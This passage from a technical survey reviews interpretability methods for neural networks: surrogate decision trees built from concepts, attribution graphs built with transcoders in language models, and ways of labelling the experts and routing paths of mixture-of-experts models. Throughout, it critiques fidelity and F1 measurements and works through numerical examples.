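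Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019), in *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, took their concepts from BRODEN, a collection of over 60,000 images with labels for materials, colours, scenes and other categories. They kept the roughly 200 concepts that had at least 1,000 examples and ran the images through ResNet50, a convolutional network (one that scans an image with small pattern detectors called filters). For each concept they trained a linear classifier on the network's activations, using equal numbers of images with and without the concept, and discarded any classifier that was less than 75% accurate. The third of the network's four main blocks gave the best classifiers, with an average accuracy of 84.4%. Colours were the easiest concepts to detect.

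Chyung and colleagues then retrained the last layer of ResNet50 to sort 3,499 photographs of flowers, dogs, cars and people. The concept classifiers turned each photograph into a list of yes/no answers, and a decision tree of depth five learned to predict the network's output from that list. The tree's predictions matched the network's output on 91.34% of photographs. In this tree, "wheel" leads to "car", and "eyebrow" without "wheel" leads to "person".

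The yes/no answers are predictions, and a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time could still pass the filter. The classifiers also learned from one image collection and ran on another. A node called "eyebrow" may respond to whole faces, since most BRODEN images with eyebrows presumably show faces too.

Even an accurate concept classifier shows only that the information is present in a layer, and the later layers may not use it. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, propose a stricter test. They copy the part of the network after the chosen layer, with its weights, and retrain the copy to detect the concept. If the copy fails, they argue, the original could not have used the concept either, because it has the same structure. This can rule a concept out if the retraining was adequate, but a success doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

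Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili also explain why a tree can represent some rules that a weighted sum of concepts cannot. Suppose a network diagnoses a disease from symptoms A and B together, or from C and D together, but not from A and C or from B and D. A weighted sum with weights $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ would need $a+b$ and $c+d$ to exceed the threshold $t$, so the four weights would total more than $2t$. It would also need $a+c$ and $b+d$ to be at most $t$, so the same weights would total at most $2t$. No weights satisfy both conditions, but a small tree can represent the rule.

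### Trees with discovered concepts

Most specialised tasks have no labels like BRODEN's. *Towards Automated Concept-based Decision Tree Explanations for CNNs* (Elshawi, Sherif and Sakr, 2021) therefore uses an algorithm to find the concepts and builds a separate tree for each image it explains. Its method, ACDTE, starts with the 100 images whose activations are closest to those of the image being explained. A segmentation program cuts these images into regions, and a clustering algorithm groups regions with similar activations. ACDTE drops groups that come from only a few images, treats each remaining group as a concept, and trains a classifier to detect it. It then trains the tree to imitate the network on the 100 images.

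One test of ACDTE used a ResNet50 trained to recognise places. One tree explains the label "coast" by the presence of "mountain" and "sea". It also yields a counterfactual, meaning a change that would lead to a different label. Of all the paths that end in another label, ACDTE picks the one with the fewest conditions that the image fails. In this tree, mountain without sea leads to "snowy mountain" if there is a tree in the picture and to "highway" if there isn't. For a coast photograph without trees, "highway" takes one change and "snowy mountain" takes two, so the method would return "highway". But this counterfactual describes the surrogate, and nobody has tested it on the network by removing the sea from the photograph and running the network again.

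Elshawi and colleagues report a fidelity of 0.87 for trees of depth ten, using the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. They measured this on the same 100 images they used to fit each tree, and a tree of that depth can have 1,024 leaves, enough to memorise them all. More informatively, the trees gave the network's label for 91% of the 1,000 images being explained, which were not used in the fitting. This figure still needs a baseline, because an image's nearest neighbours often share its label, so a tree with no tests might also do well by returning the most common label.

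They also rebuilt the trees without the ten most tightly grouped concepts, and accuracy on the images used for fitting fell from 92.4% to 75.3%. The trees evidently relied on those concepts, but the experiment can't show whether the network did, because it left the network unchanged.

Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, use a different way of finding concepts. The last convolutional layer produces a list of numbers for each position in an image. Their method, TreeICE, stacks these lists into a matrix $A$ and looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

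$$A \approx S D.$$

Each concept is a direction in $D$, and $S$ records how strongly it is present at each position. Because no entries are negative, concepts can only add to one another, so they tend to resemble parts of an object. Averaging $S$ over the positions gives one score per concept for the whole image, and the tree tests whether a score is above a threshold. The concepts have no names, so each is represented by the five images that score highest on it, and the reader has to recognise what they have in common, such as a yellow body.

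Mutahar and Miller used photographs of birds, with 4 to 14 species at a time and 5 to 30 concepts. Averaged over these settings, trees of depth ten agreed with the network on 78.71% of test images. Weighted sums of the same kind of concepts agreed on 88.93%, but people in the study found the trees easier to interpret.

The gap probably comes from the form of ResNet50's last layer, which computes a weighted sum of averaged activations. The linear explanation reused that layer's weights and also computed a weighted sum, but the tree had to approximate the sum with a series of yes/no tests. With only five concepts, however, the linear explanation's fidelity fell to 20% or lower in some settings, while the tree's stayed above 50%.

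| Version | Images to classify | Source of concepts | Maximum depth | Fidelity | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chyung and colleagues, 2019 | Four everyday classes | Labelled images | 5 | 91.34% | Validation images |
| ACDTE, 2021 | Thirty kinds of place, one tree per image | Clusters of image regions | 10 | 0.87 (F1) | The images used for fitting |
| | | | | 91% | The images being explained |
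| TreeICE, 2022 | 4 to 14 bird species | Non-negative factors | 10 | 78.71% | Test images |

Comparing the rows doesn't show which method is better, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Telling a flower from a car is much easier than telling two warblers apart, and a tree that covers only one image's neighbours has less to imitate than a tree for the whole dataset.

### What a fidelity of 90% leaves open

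Suppose a network sorts photographs into "car" and "other". It gives one point each for a wheel, a headlight and a windscreen, and outputs "car" if the total is at least two. The network has no branches, since it adds up the three scores in the same way for every photograph. An analyst who knows only the network's outputs compares it with three trees on 100 held-out photographs. Each tree tests for a single concept and outputs "car" if that concept is present.

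| Wheel | Headlight | Windscreen | Photographs | Network | Wheel tree | Windscreen tree | Headlight tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 40 | Car | Car | Car | Car |
| Yes | Yes | No | 5 | Car | Car | Other | Car |
| No | Yes | Yes | 5 | Car | Other | Car | Car |
| Yes | No | No | 5 | Other | Car | Other | Other |
| No | No | Yes | 5 | Other | Other | Car | Other |
| No | No | No | 40 | Other | Other | Other | Other |
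| **Fidelity** | | | | | **90%** | **90%** | **100%** |

The wheel tree and the windscreen tree are equally good by this measure, but they explain the same car differently. A headlight counts for no more than a wheel, yet the headlight tree matches the network on every photograph in the sample because none happens to show a wheel and a windscreen without a headlight. The network would label such a photograph "car" and the tree would label it "other".

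More photographs would expose that mistake, but they wouldn't reveal the path, because more than one tree can reproduce the two-out-of-three rule exactly. A larger tree can do so by testing the wheel first, then the headlight, and the windscreen only if the first two answers differ. Another can start with the windscreen. Both trees would match the network's output on every possible photograph, but they give different paths, and the network follows neither.

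This is also a practical problem, because a slightly different sample can produce a different tree. Mutahar and Miller describe the trees from CNN2DT, a similar method from 2020, as unstable when the amount of training data changes.

A fidelity figure is still useful because it indicates how often the tree will match the network's output on similar inputs, and a low figure is a good reason to discard the tree. It should appear next to the score of a tree with no tests, because if the network labelled 90 of the 100 photographs "car", always answering "car" would also score 90%. Where the tree and the network disagree, the analyst should report that there is no explanation, since the tree's path ends at a different label from the network's.

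### Imitating only the last layers

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán reduce the guesswork by imitating less of the network. They keep the convolutional layers and use a decision tree to replace only the fully connected layers that follow. Their example is LeNet-5, a small network that sorts pictures of clothing into ten classes. The tree receives 400 activations from the last convolutional layer, and each node tests a weighted sum of some of them. With a depth of five and only 12 leaves, the tree has a test error of 11.7%, about one percentage point higher than the network's.

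These are errors against the true labels, so they don't measure fidelity. If the network's error is about 10.7%, the two models could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 22% of the pictures.

The tree is this small only because its tests are complicated. The root alone combines 122 activations. When Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán allowed only one activation per test, the best tree from a standard algorithm had a depth of 31 and an error of 23.4%. The nodes in their small tree have no concept names, so the researchers worked out which part of the picture each node depends on. The node that separates bags from sneakers uses 32 activations, mostly from the top left, where a bag has a corner and a sneaker has a gap.

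The tree's explanation was tested on an oddly shaped bag that both the network and the tree had labelled as a shoe. Drawing in the bag's missing corner led both models to label it correctly. This is better evidence than a fidelity score because the original network also changed its output as the tree predicted.

An organisation could also deploy the hybrid instead of the original network. The tree's path would then be the deployed model's decision path, although the convolutional layers before the tree would remain unexplained.

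### Linking concepts from layer to layer

The second approach keeps the whole network and tries to reconstruct what happens inside it. Its forerunners are methods for finding critical pathways. Each channel in a convolutional layer holds the output of one filter, and a critical pathway is a small set of channels from each layer that together are enough to preserve the network's output on one image. A typical method multiplies each channel by an adjustable number, called a gate, and pushes as many gates as possible to zero while keeping the output the same. The channels with nonzero gates form the pathway.

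Such a pathway is a list of channel numbers, with no indication of what the channels respond to. It may not be unique, because if two channels carry the same information, the search can close either one.

Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptFlow*, add concepts to the channels and links between them. They start with a fixed set of concepts arranged in levels. For a network that sorts handwritten digits into even and odd, they use 21 concepts on three levels: strokes, shapes such as corners, and the digits themselves. An attention module at the end of the network scores how relevant each concept is to an image. In their experiments they train this module together with the network, so anyone starting with a trained network has to add the module and train it first.

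The next step is to score the concepts for individual filters. A visualisation program produces a picture of the patterns one filter has learned to detect. Mu and colleagues overlay this picture on the input, run the result through the network and record the concept scores. The overlay strengthens whatever the filter responds to, so a filter for corners should raise the score of "cornered shape".

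They repeat this for many images and look for concepts that rise and fall together in neighbouring layers. Their measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of images and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of image $i$. Suppose that for five images, "cornered shape" in a first-layer filter has the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and "digit 7" in a second-layer filter has 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. If the absolute value of $\rho$ is above a chosen threshold, Mu and colleagues record a flow from "cornered shape" to "digit 7". They consider only the most active concepts of each filter and leave out links from a concept to itself.

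Finally, they divide each correlation by its row total, so a row of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 becomes transition probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Two layers of 64 filters have 4,096 pairs of filters, each with its own table of probabilities, so they cluster the tables and show only typical ones. For the digit 7, "vertical stroke" and "curve" lead to "cornered shape", which leads to "digit 7". In a second network, which separates carnivores from herbivores, "black" and "furry" lead to body parts such as "tail", then to traits such as "fast", and then to "seal".

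The links in these sequences are weaker evidence of reasoning than the arrows suggest. Two scores can rise together because both depend on the image. Pictures of sevens contain corners, so "cornered shape" and "digit 7" would correlate even if neither filter affected the other. Mu and colleagues use the absolute value of the correlation, so two concepts that always move in opposite directions also count as a flow. Dividing by the row total hides how weak a link is, since correlations of 0.09, 0.03 and 0.03 give practically the same probabilities as the stronger ones above. Calculating a correlation requires many images, so the result describes a class of images rather than the path of a single one.

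Mu and colleagues tested the links by setting the weights between linked filters to zero. On the digits, removing nearly 30% of the connections reduced accuracy from 99.6% to about 50%, which is chance level. When they instead removed connections without a recorded flow, accuracy was still around 60% after nearly 95% of them had been removed. The linked connections therefore matter more to the output, but the test doesn't establish that they carry the concepts they are labelled with.

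The animal results are less clear. Removing the linked connections did not produce the steepest drop in accuracy, but accuracy eventually fell to 40%. Mu and colleagues interpret this as damage to the network's semantic structure because it is worse than guessing. A simpler possible explanation is that the damaged network always outputs the rarer class, which would score exactly 40% because the two classes are split 60:40.

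### Attribution graphs in language models

Language models are harder to trace in this way. Most are transformers, in which each layer uses attention to move information between tokens and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) to process each token separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explained in 2024 that an interpretable feature usually combines very many MLP neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so following a feature through an MLP leads to an enormous circuit. To address this, they use a transcoder, a wider layer that resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, with only a few features active at a time.

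Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic extended this to whole language models in *Circuit Tracing*. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained one with 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and one with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the small model's MLPs with the features, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the researchers had excluded any on which the model was more than 80% confident.

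A replacement model that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a single output, so for each prompt Ameisen and colleagues add back the difference between every MLP's real output and its reconstruction. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output, but this match is not evidence that the features are right, because the correction guarantees it.

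An attribution graph describes this corrected model on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens, and error nodes, which stand for the added corrections. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect on $t$ of one unit of $s$, summed over all the direct routes between them. The values of the edges into a feature add up to its input.

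As an example with invented numbers, suppose that on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3.0 and a weight of 0.4 to the feature "say Austin", so the edge between them has a value of 1.2. A "capital" feature contributes 0.5 and an error node 0.3, for a total input of 2.0. If "say Austin" becomes active only at an input of at least 1.5, the graph predicts that switching off "Texas" would reduce the input to 0.8 and turn off "say Austin". A researcher can test that prediction on the original model.

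Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe the graph for this prompt in Gemma-2, a small open model. It contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but also shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. Ameisen and colleagues also found parallel paths when a model adds numbers. For 36 + 59, one group of features works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum, and both contribute to the answer, 95. The model uses such routes together, whereas a decision tree follows one branch at each split, so a single "path" through the model's graph is an analyst's selection.

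### How much the graph leaves out

The error nodes show part of what is missing. They have no incoming edges, so any influence that reaches one can't be traced back further. To add up the influence along all paths, Ameisen and colleagues make the edge values positive and scale them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these values, the total influence between nodes is

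$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $A^2$ covers paths of two steps, $A^3$ paths of three steps, and so on.

Suppose that in a small graph the output gets 0.7 of its input from one feature, 0.1 directly from the prompt and 0.2 from an error node. The feature gets 0.8 of its input from the prompt and 0.2 from another error node. Both nodes then have 80% of their input explained, but the prompt's total influence on the output is only 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66. The explained fractions multiply along a path, so a path of four steps, each 80% explained, would be only 41% explained.

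Ameisen and colleagues report two scores. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to the important nodes that is explained, and the replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced all the way from the prompt. In one example graph for the small model, the scores are 0.80 and 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, which makes the paths longer, they are 0.78 and 0.37.

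These scores apply to the full graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To make it readable, the researchers delete the nodes with little influence. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness is 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept by default. They then group similar features by hand and draw a diagram of the most interesting parts, which is the version most readers see. They chose not to measure how much of the output these diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

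The graphs also have a gap around attention that none of these scores cover. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph shows what information moves from one token to another but not why it moves there. For example, in a graph of the model completing the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing the attention patterns.

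The explained part can also be wrong. When the researchers switched off individual features in the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. That is good enough for choosing which hypotheses to test, but not for trusting an edge without testing it. The discrepancies grew when they followed the effects of a change over several layers.

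The number of steps in a path also depends on the transcoder. For a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in the first layer. Lindsey and colleagues raise a related problem with addition. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs show "lookup table" features for particular combinations of digits. A transcoder may reproduce the right outputs while breaking up a structure the model uses as a whole.

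### Later attribution graphs

The method spread quickly after Anthropic released tools for it in May 2025, and most follow-ups from 2026 keep the procedure but change what the graph explains. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only the differences between a base model and a version trained to reason. In one case study, the features that contribute most to the word "Wait" promote backtracking. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the computation behind a linear concept classifier instead of an output token, which could help because such a classifier shows only that a concept is present.

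Researchers have also applied the graphs to images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relies on human experts to extract the final circuit from the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) covers diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many steps. Each graph explains a single feature, such as "cat eyes", at one position and one step, so explaining a whole image would take many graphs.

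Size is also a constraint for language models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential features for each prompt, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) proposes breaking the graph down in stages and ends with a causal check of the resulting circuit.

### Choosing a surrogate or a reconstruction

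| | Surrogate tree | ConceptFlow | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before the first explanation | Find concepts, train their classifiers, fit the tree | Define concepts in levels, train the attention module | Train a transcoder, with up to millions of features |
| Work per input | One run of the network, then a few tests; ACDTE needs a new tree for each image | One run for every filter, and many images for each correlation | Compute the edges between thousands of nodes, prune, then label and group features by hand |
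| Result | One path with a test at each step | Typical links between concepts for a class | A graph of parallel paths for one prompt |
| What it approximates | The network's outputs | How concept scores vary together across layers | The calculation on one prompt, with attention fixed |

The surrogate tree needs less computation. Once Chyung and colleagues had the activations, they needed only a few seconds to get the concept predictions and fit a tree, and the same tree applies to every input. ConceptFlow's five-layer animal network has 384 filters, so each image requires 384 runs. A tree also produces a short path that a loan officer or a doctor can read without training. It covers many inputs at once, whereas an attribution graph covers only one. Lindsey and colleagues compare such a graph to an execution trace, because it can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers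 in general.

A reconstruction is worth the effort when someone needs to know how the network produced a particular output. Its nodes correspond to places in the network, so a researcher can change one of those places and see whether the output changes as predicted. A surrogate's nodes usually don't correspond to places in the network. If the wheel tree and the windscreen tree fit equally well, the analyst can't tell from the trees which concept mattered and has to examine the network itself.

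An analyst could also use the two methods together. Running a surrogate over thousands of scans might show that the path to "malignant" often includes a concept with no medical relevance, such as a ruler beside the lesion. The analyst could then apply the more laborious reconstruction to a few of those scans.

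## Naming the routes tokens take through mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has its own decision path, so an analyst doesn't have to fit a surrogate or reconstruct the path. But the path is only a list of numbers, such as expert 7 in layer 8 and expert 21 in layer 9, and the analyst has to attach concepts to it. The analyst first has to choose whether to name the experts or the paths.

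Naming experts is less work than naming paths. gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers of 32 experts, so it would need 768 names, and a token's explanation would be the names along its path. This works only if each expert has one meaning that fits in a short name. If an expert processes both dates and spices, any single name will be wrong for many of its tokens. The analyst may then do better to look for meaning in combinations of experts.

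### One phrase for each expert

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that a single phrase is usually enough to label an expert. They labelled the experts in eight layers of OLMoE-1B-7B, three layers of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. OLMoE-1B-7B is an open model with 16 layers, each of which selects 8 of 64 experts for each token.

For each expert, they first looked for the passages in which it had the largest effect. They measured this effect by multiplying the router weight by the length of the expert's output vector, because an expert with a high weight may still have an output close to zero. For example, an expert with a weight of 0.6 and an output of length 5 scores 3, while one with a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 20 scores 6.

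They ran 2 million tokens through each model in passages of 32 tokens and kept the 40 highest-scoring passages for each expert. A language model read 20 of them, along with the next tokens that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. A second language model then received the label, 10 of the expert's other passages, and 10 passages from other experts in the same layer, and judged which passages fit the label. These judgments had an F1 score above 0.8 for most experts.

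The labels are often very specific. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and its label had a perfect score. Another expert, whose label scored 0.82, supplies terms from role-playing games. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects such as biology.

Most failures came from labels that were too narrow. One expert responds to verbs after words like "to" and "can", but its label mentioned only verbs of "achievement and overcoming", because a few of the 20 passages contained words like "defeat" and "prevail". With this label, the second model accepted only one of the ten passages it should have and no wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.18.

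A more general problem is that these labels describe what an expert contributes, which may differ from why the router selects it. The role-playing expert mostly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into". Herbst and colleagues measured how far an expert's tokens depart from the average mix in its layer, from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). With the vocabulary divided into 5,000 groups, this expert scored 0.10 for the tokens it receives and 0.42 for the tokens it promotes. A step in a decision path is a routing choice, so "role-playing games" would be a misleading name for the step that sends "and" to this expert.

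Herbst and colleagues also tested 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences written from the labels alone. Each sentence had a trigger word that should go to the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word in its layer, but OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so a selected expert will usually be in the top eight anyway. The router consistently selected the expert on the sentences written for it, which is the useful result. In the control sentences, written for other experts, the router passed over the expert in 80% of cases, compared with 87.5% if it had selected 8 of the 64 experts at random. The model was not changed, so this was not an intervention.

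The case for naming experts also rests on evidence from their neurons. Herbst and colleagues trained classifiers to detect 58 concepts from only a few neurons at a time, and classifiers using a single neuron did much better with neurons from experts than with neurons from dense networks. The mixture-of-experts model OLMoE even outperformed OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses seven times as many parameters per token. However, for each concept they reported the best of OLMo-7B's 32 layers and the best of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, which gave OLMoE more chances of a high score.

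### Eleven clusters behind one expert

Lasy and colleagues doubt that a single phrase can describe when the router selects an expert. Text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so several must share each expert. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, these topics are similar, such as diseases, anatomy and surgery. Lasy and colleagues favour the superposed specialisation hypothesis, under which the topics are unrelated.

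They give two reasons to expect unrelated topics within a single expert. First, diseases and anatomy often appear in the same passage and could interfere with each other inside an expert, whereas diseases and electronic components rarely appear together. Second, training usually penalises uneven use of the experts, so if a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to avoid the penalty. This reason is weaker for OLMoE, whose batches hold 4 million tokens and presumably cover many subjects.

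To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 SAE features that best predicted each expert's selection. A language model had labelled every feature, and a clustering algorithm sorted the labels by meaning into about 50 groups. They reasoned that if an expert covered one coherent domain, all 20 of its features should be in the same group. On average, each expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE.

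Requiring a single group is strict, because a medical expert could have features in separate groups for drugs and anatomy. If 20 features fall at random into 50 equal groups, each group stays empty with probability $(49/50)^{20} = 0.668$, so the expected number of occupied groups is $50 \times (1 - 0.668) = 16.6$. The experts' features occupy well below that number, so they do have something in common, but 11 groups are still far too many for one phrase to describe.

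A second test used the Pile, a text collection whose parts include GitHub code, scientific papers and medical abstracts. For most pairs of an expert and a part, the part made up no more of the expert's tokens than of the whole collection. For an expert devoted to law or medicine, the share of tokens from that subject would have been several times higher. This is evidence against experts that specialize in broad subjects, an idea Herbst and colleagues also reject. It doesn't rule out an expert for closing brackets, since brackets appear in both code and scientific papers.

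### How RouterInterp describes an expert

Lasy and colleagues built on this result with RouterInterp, a three-stage method that describes an expert by several patterns instead of one.

The first stage finds the features that lead to the expert's selection. Let $r_i$ be the router's score for expert $i$ on one token, and let $\tau_i$ be the score it has to beat. If the router selects $k$ experts, $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the others. The routing margin is

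$$m_i = r_i - \tau_i,$$

and the router selects the expert when this is positive. In the earlier example, the token "Tuesday" had scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.5 and −1.0, and the router selected two experts. The second-highest score among expert 3's rivals is 0.5, so its margin is 1.0.

The contribution of feature $f$ to the margin is approximately

$$c_{if} = z_f\, d_f \cdot \nabla m_i,$$

where $z_f$ is the feature's activation, $d_f$ is its direction in the hidden state, and $\nabla m_i$ gives the change in the margin for small changes to the hidden state. Suppose a feature for temporal expressions contributes 1.2 on "Tuesday". Without it, the margin would be −0.2 and expert 2 would take expert 3's place.

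A feature can contribute on every token without helping to explain the choice of expert. RouterInterp therefore sets negative contributions to zero, averages them over tokens that went to the expert, and subtracts the average over tokens that did not. If the temporal feature averages 0.9 on the first group and 0.2 on the second, it scores 0.7. A feature for English text that averages 0.5 on both scores zero. RouterInterp keeps the 45 highest-scoring features for each expert. A feature can belong to only one expert, so if two experts depend on the temporal feature, the list for one of them will omit it.

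For each feature, the second stage collects two sets of passages in which the feature is active, one where the router selected the expert and one where it did not. Suppose the router sends dates to expert 3 in news reports but to other experts in computer logs. Comparing the two sets would then show that "dates" is too broad a description of what expert 3 receives.

In the third stage, a language model reads both sets for all 45 features and writes one description, merging patterns that overlap and listing the others separately. For one randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the description covers words for injuries such as "bruised", technical and structured writing, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. The technical and structured writing includes code, mathematics, legal citations and medical terms, so that part of the description would fit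 a large share of the passages in any technical collection.

Lasy and colleagues scored each description by giving it to another language model, along with 15 passages in which the router had selected the expert and 85 in which it had not. The model judged whether the highlighted tokens in each passage fitted the description. They tested other methods the same way.

| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
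|---|---|---|
| None: always answer that the expert was selected | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The 100 tokens that most often go to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| A label made by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| A description from whole passages, without features | 0.42 | n/a |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The features account for much of the improvement. Using descriptions written from whole passages, the scoring model recognised 81% of the positive passages, but only 30% of the passages it accepted were positive. Using descriptions from one version of RouterInterp, it recognised 64% of the positive passages, and 47% of those it accepted were positive. It therefore found about 10 of the 15 positive passages and wrongly accepted about 11 of the 85 negative ones. The description is informative about the router's choices, but about half of the positive predictions made from it would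 be wrong.

Part of the shortfall arises when the features are converted into words. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier that worked directly from all the active features predicted the router's selections with an F1 of 0.73, whereas RouterInterp's descriptions scored about 0.46. The two tests differ, so the gap is only a rough measure of what the conversion loses. Longer descriptions help a little, as going from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens to the average description and raised the score by only 0.03.

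Two people also judged 150 of the passages. They agreed with each other on 81% and with the language model on 86%, so the automated scores are probably close to what human readers would give.

### Why an F1 of 0.8 can be worse than it looks

A score above 0.8 for a short phrase seems much better than 0.49 for a long description, but the two papers measured different things. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall $R$:

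$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Suppose someone ignores the description and always answers "yes". Recall is then 1, and precision equals the share $\pi$ of positive examples in the test, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi}.$$

Herbst and colleagues used 10 positive and 10 negative examples, so $\pi = 0.5$ and always answering "yes" scores 1/1.5 = 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative examples, so $\pi = 0.15$ and the same strategy scores 0.30/1.15 = 0.26. A score of 0.49 in the second study is therefore further above its baseline (by 0.23) than a score of 0.8 in the first (by 0.13).

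The share of positives affects the scores of good descriptions too. A description might lead a reader to accept 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones. On the balanced test, the reader accepts 8 positives and 2 negatives, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. On the other test, the reader accepts 12 positives and 17 negatives. Precision falls to 12/29, or 0.41, and F1 falls to 0.55, although the description and the reader are the same.

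Conversely, RouterInterp's average rates, 64% of positives and about 13% of negatives, would give an F1 of about 0.72 on a balanced test. This figure is approximate because the F1 of average rates is not the average of the experts' F1 scores, but it removes most of the apparent difference between the papers.

The remaining difference may come from the choice of examples. Herbst and colleagues took their positive examples from the 40 strongest passages out of about 62,500. An OLMoE expert processes an eighth of all tokens on average, which would be 250,000 of the 2 million, so a label can fit those 40 passages perfectly without describing the other tokens the expert processes. This would also explain why their labels did so much worse when Lasy and colleagues tested them on ordinary examples. On OLMoE, 19% of those labels were so narrow that they scored exactly zero. However, the comparison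 favours RouterInterp in one respect, since the test is about when the router selects an expert, which is what RouterInterp is meant to describe.

The test with 85 negatives is closer to actual use, because gpt-oss-20b sends an average of 12.5% of tokens to each expert. It is still artificial, because the router never selected the expert in any of the negative passages. If the router chose independently for each token, an expert that receives 12.5% of tokens would be absent from only 1.4% of 32-token passages. The negatives may therefore be unusual passages that are easier to tell apart than two neighbouring tokens in the same sentence.

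A score for an expert's name should therefore be reported with the share of positive examples, the score for always answering "yes", and how the examples were chosen. The examples for a decision path need to include ordinary tokens, because the steps an auditor looks up will usually involve them.

### The part of a token that the router responds to

An expert that processes many unrelated topics may still be informative as part of a token's path through several layers. Suppose that expert 5 in one layer processes dates and spices, and expert 9 in the next layer processes dates and closing brackets. Neither expert has a single meaning, but a token that passes through both is probably a date. Lasy and colleagues suggest that paths may be easier to interpret than experts for reasons like this, though they did not test this suggestion.

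Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, make this their main claim. They first separate the part of a hidden state that can affect the router's choice from the part that cannot. The router computes its scores by multiplying the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $R$, which has one row of weights per expert. Any part of $h$ that is perpendicular to all these rows adds nothing to any score.

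If a hidden state is (2, 1, 5) and two experts have the weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the experts' scores are 2 and 1. Changing the 5 to −40 would not affect either score, so the hidden state splits into a router-visible part, (2, 1, 0), and a router-blind part, (0, 0, 5).

In a real model, the rows of $R$ point in arbitrary directions. Ye and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, to find a set of perpendicular directions $V$ that span the same space as the rows. Then

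$$h^{\text{vis}} = VV^{\top}h, \qquad h^{\text{blind}} = h - h^{\text{vis}}, \qquad R\,h^{\text{blind}} = 0.$$

The last equation follows from the construction, so it needs no experiment. The hidden states of gpt-oss-20b have 2,880 dimensions and each layer has 32 experts, so the visible part has at most 32 dimensions and the blind part at least 2,848. The selected experts process both parts, so the blind part can affect the output and the routing in later layers.

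Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on each part to predict which expert would get the highest score. Across six models, classifiers using the visible part predicted the expert in the same layer about 99% of the time, but the expert in the next layer only about 35% of the time. Classifiers using the blind part predicted the next layer's expert 65–75% of the time. Ye and colleagues infer that the experts use the blind part to prepare the information the next router uses, so that each layer sorts the tokens by a different property. They therefore expect a sequence of coarse choices to add up to a precise one.

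The blind part also predicted the expert in the same layer about 67% of the time, even though it cannot influence that choice. The two parts are correlated because they belong to the same token. Finding that a property predicts routing therefore doesn't show that the router responds to it.

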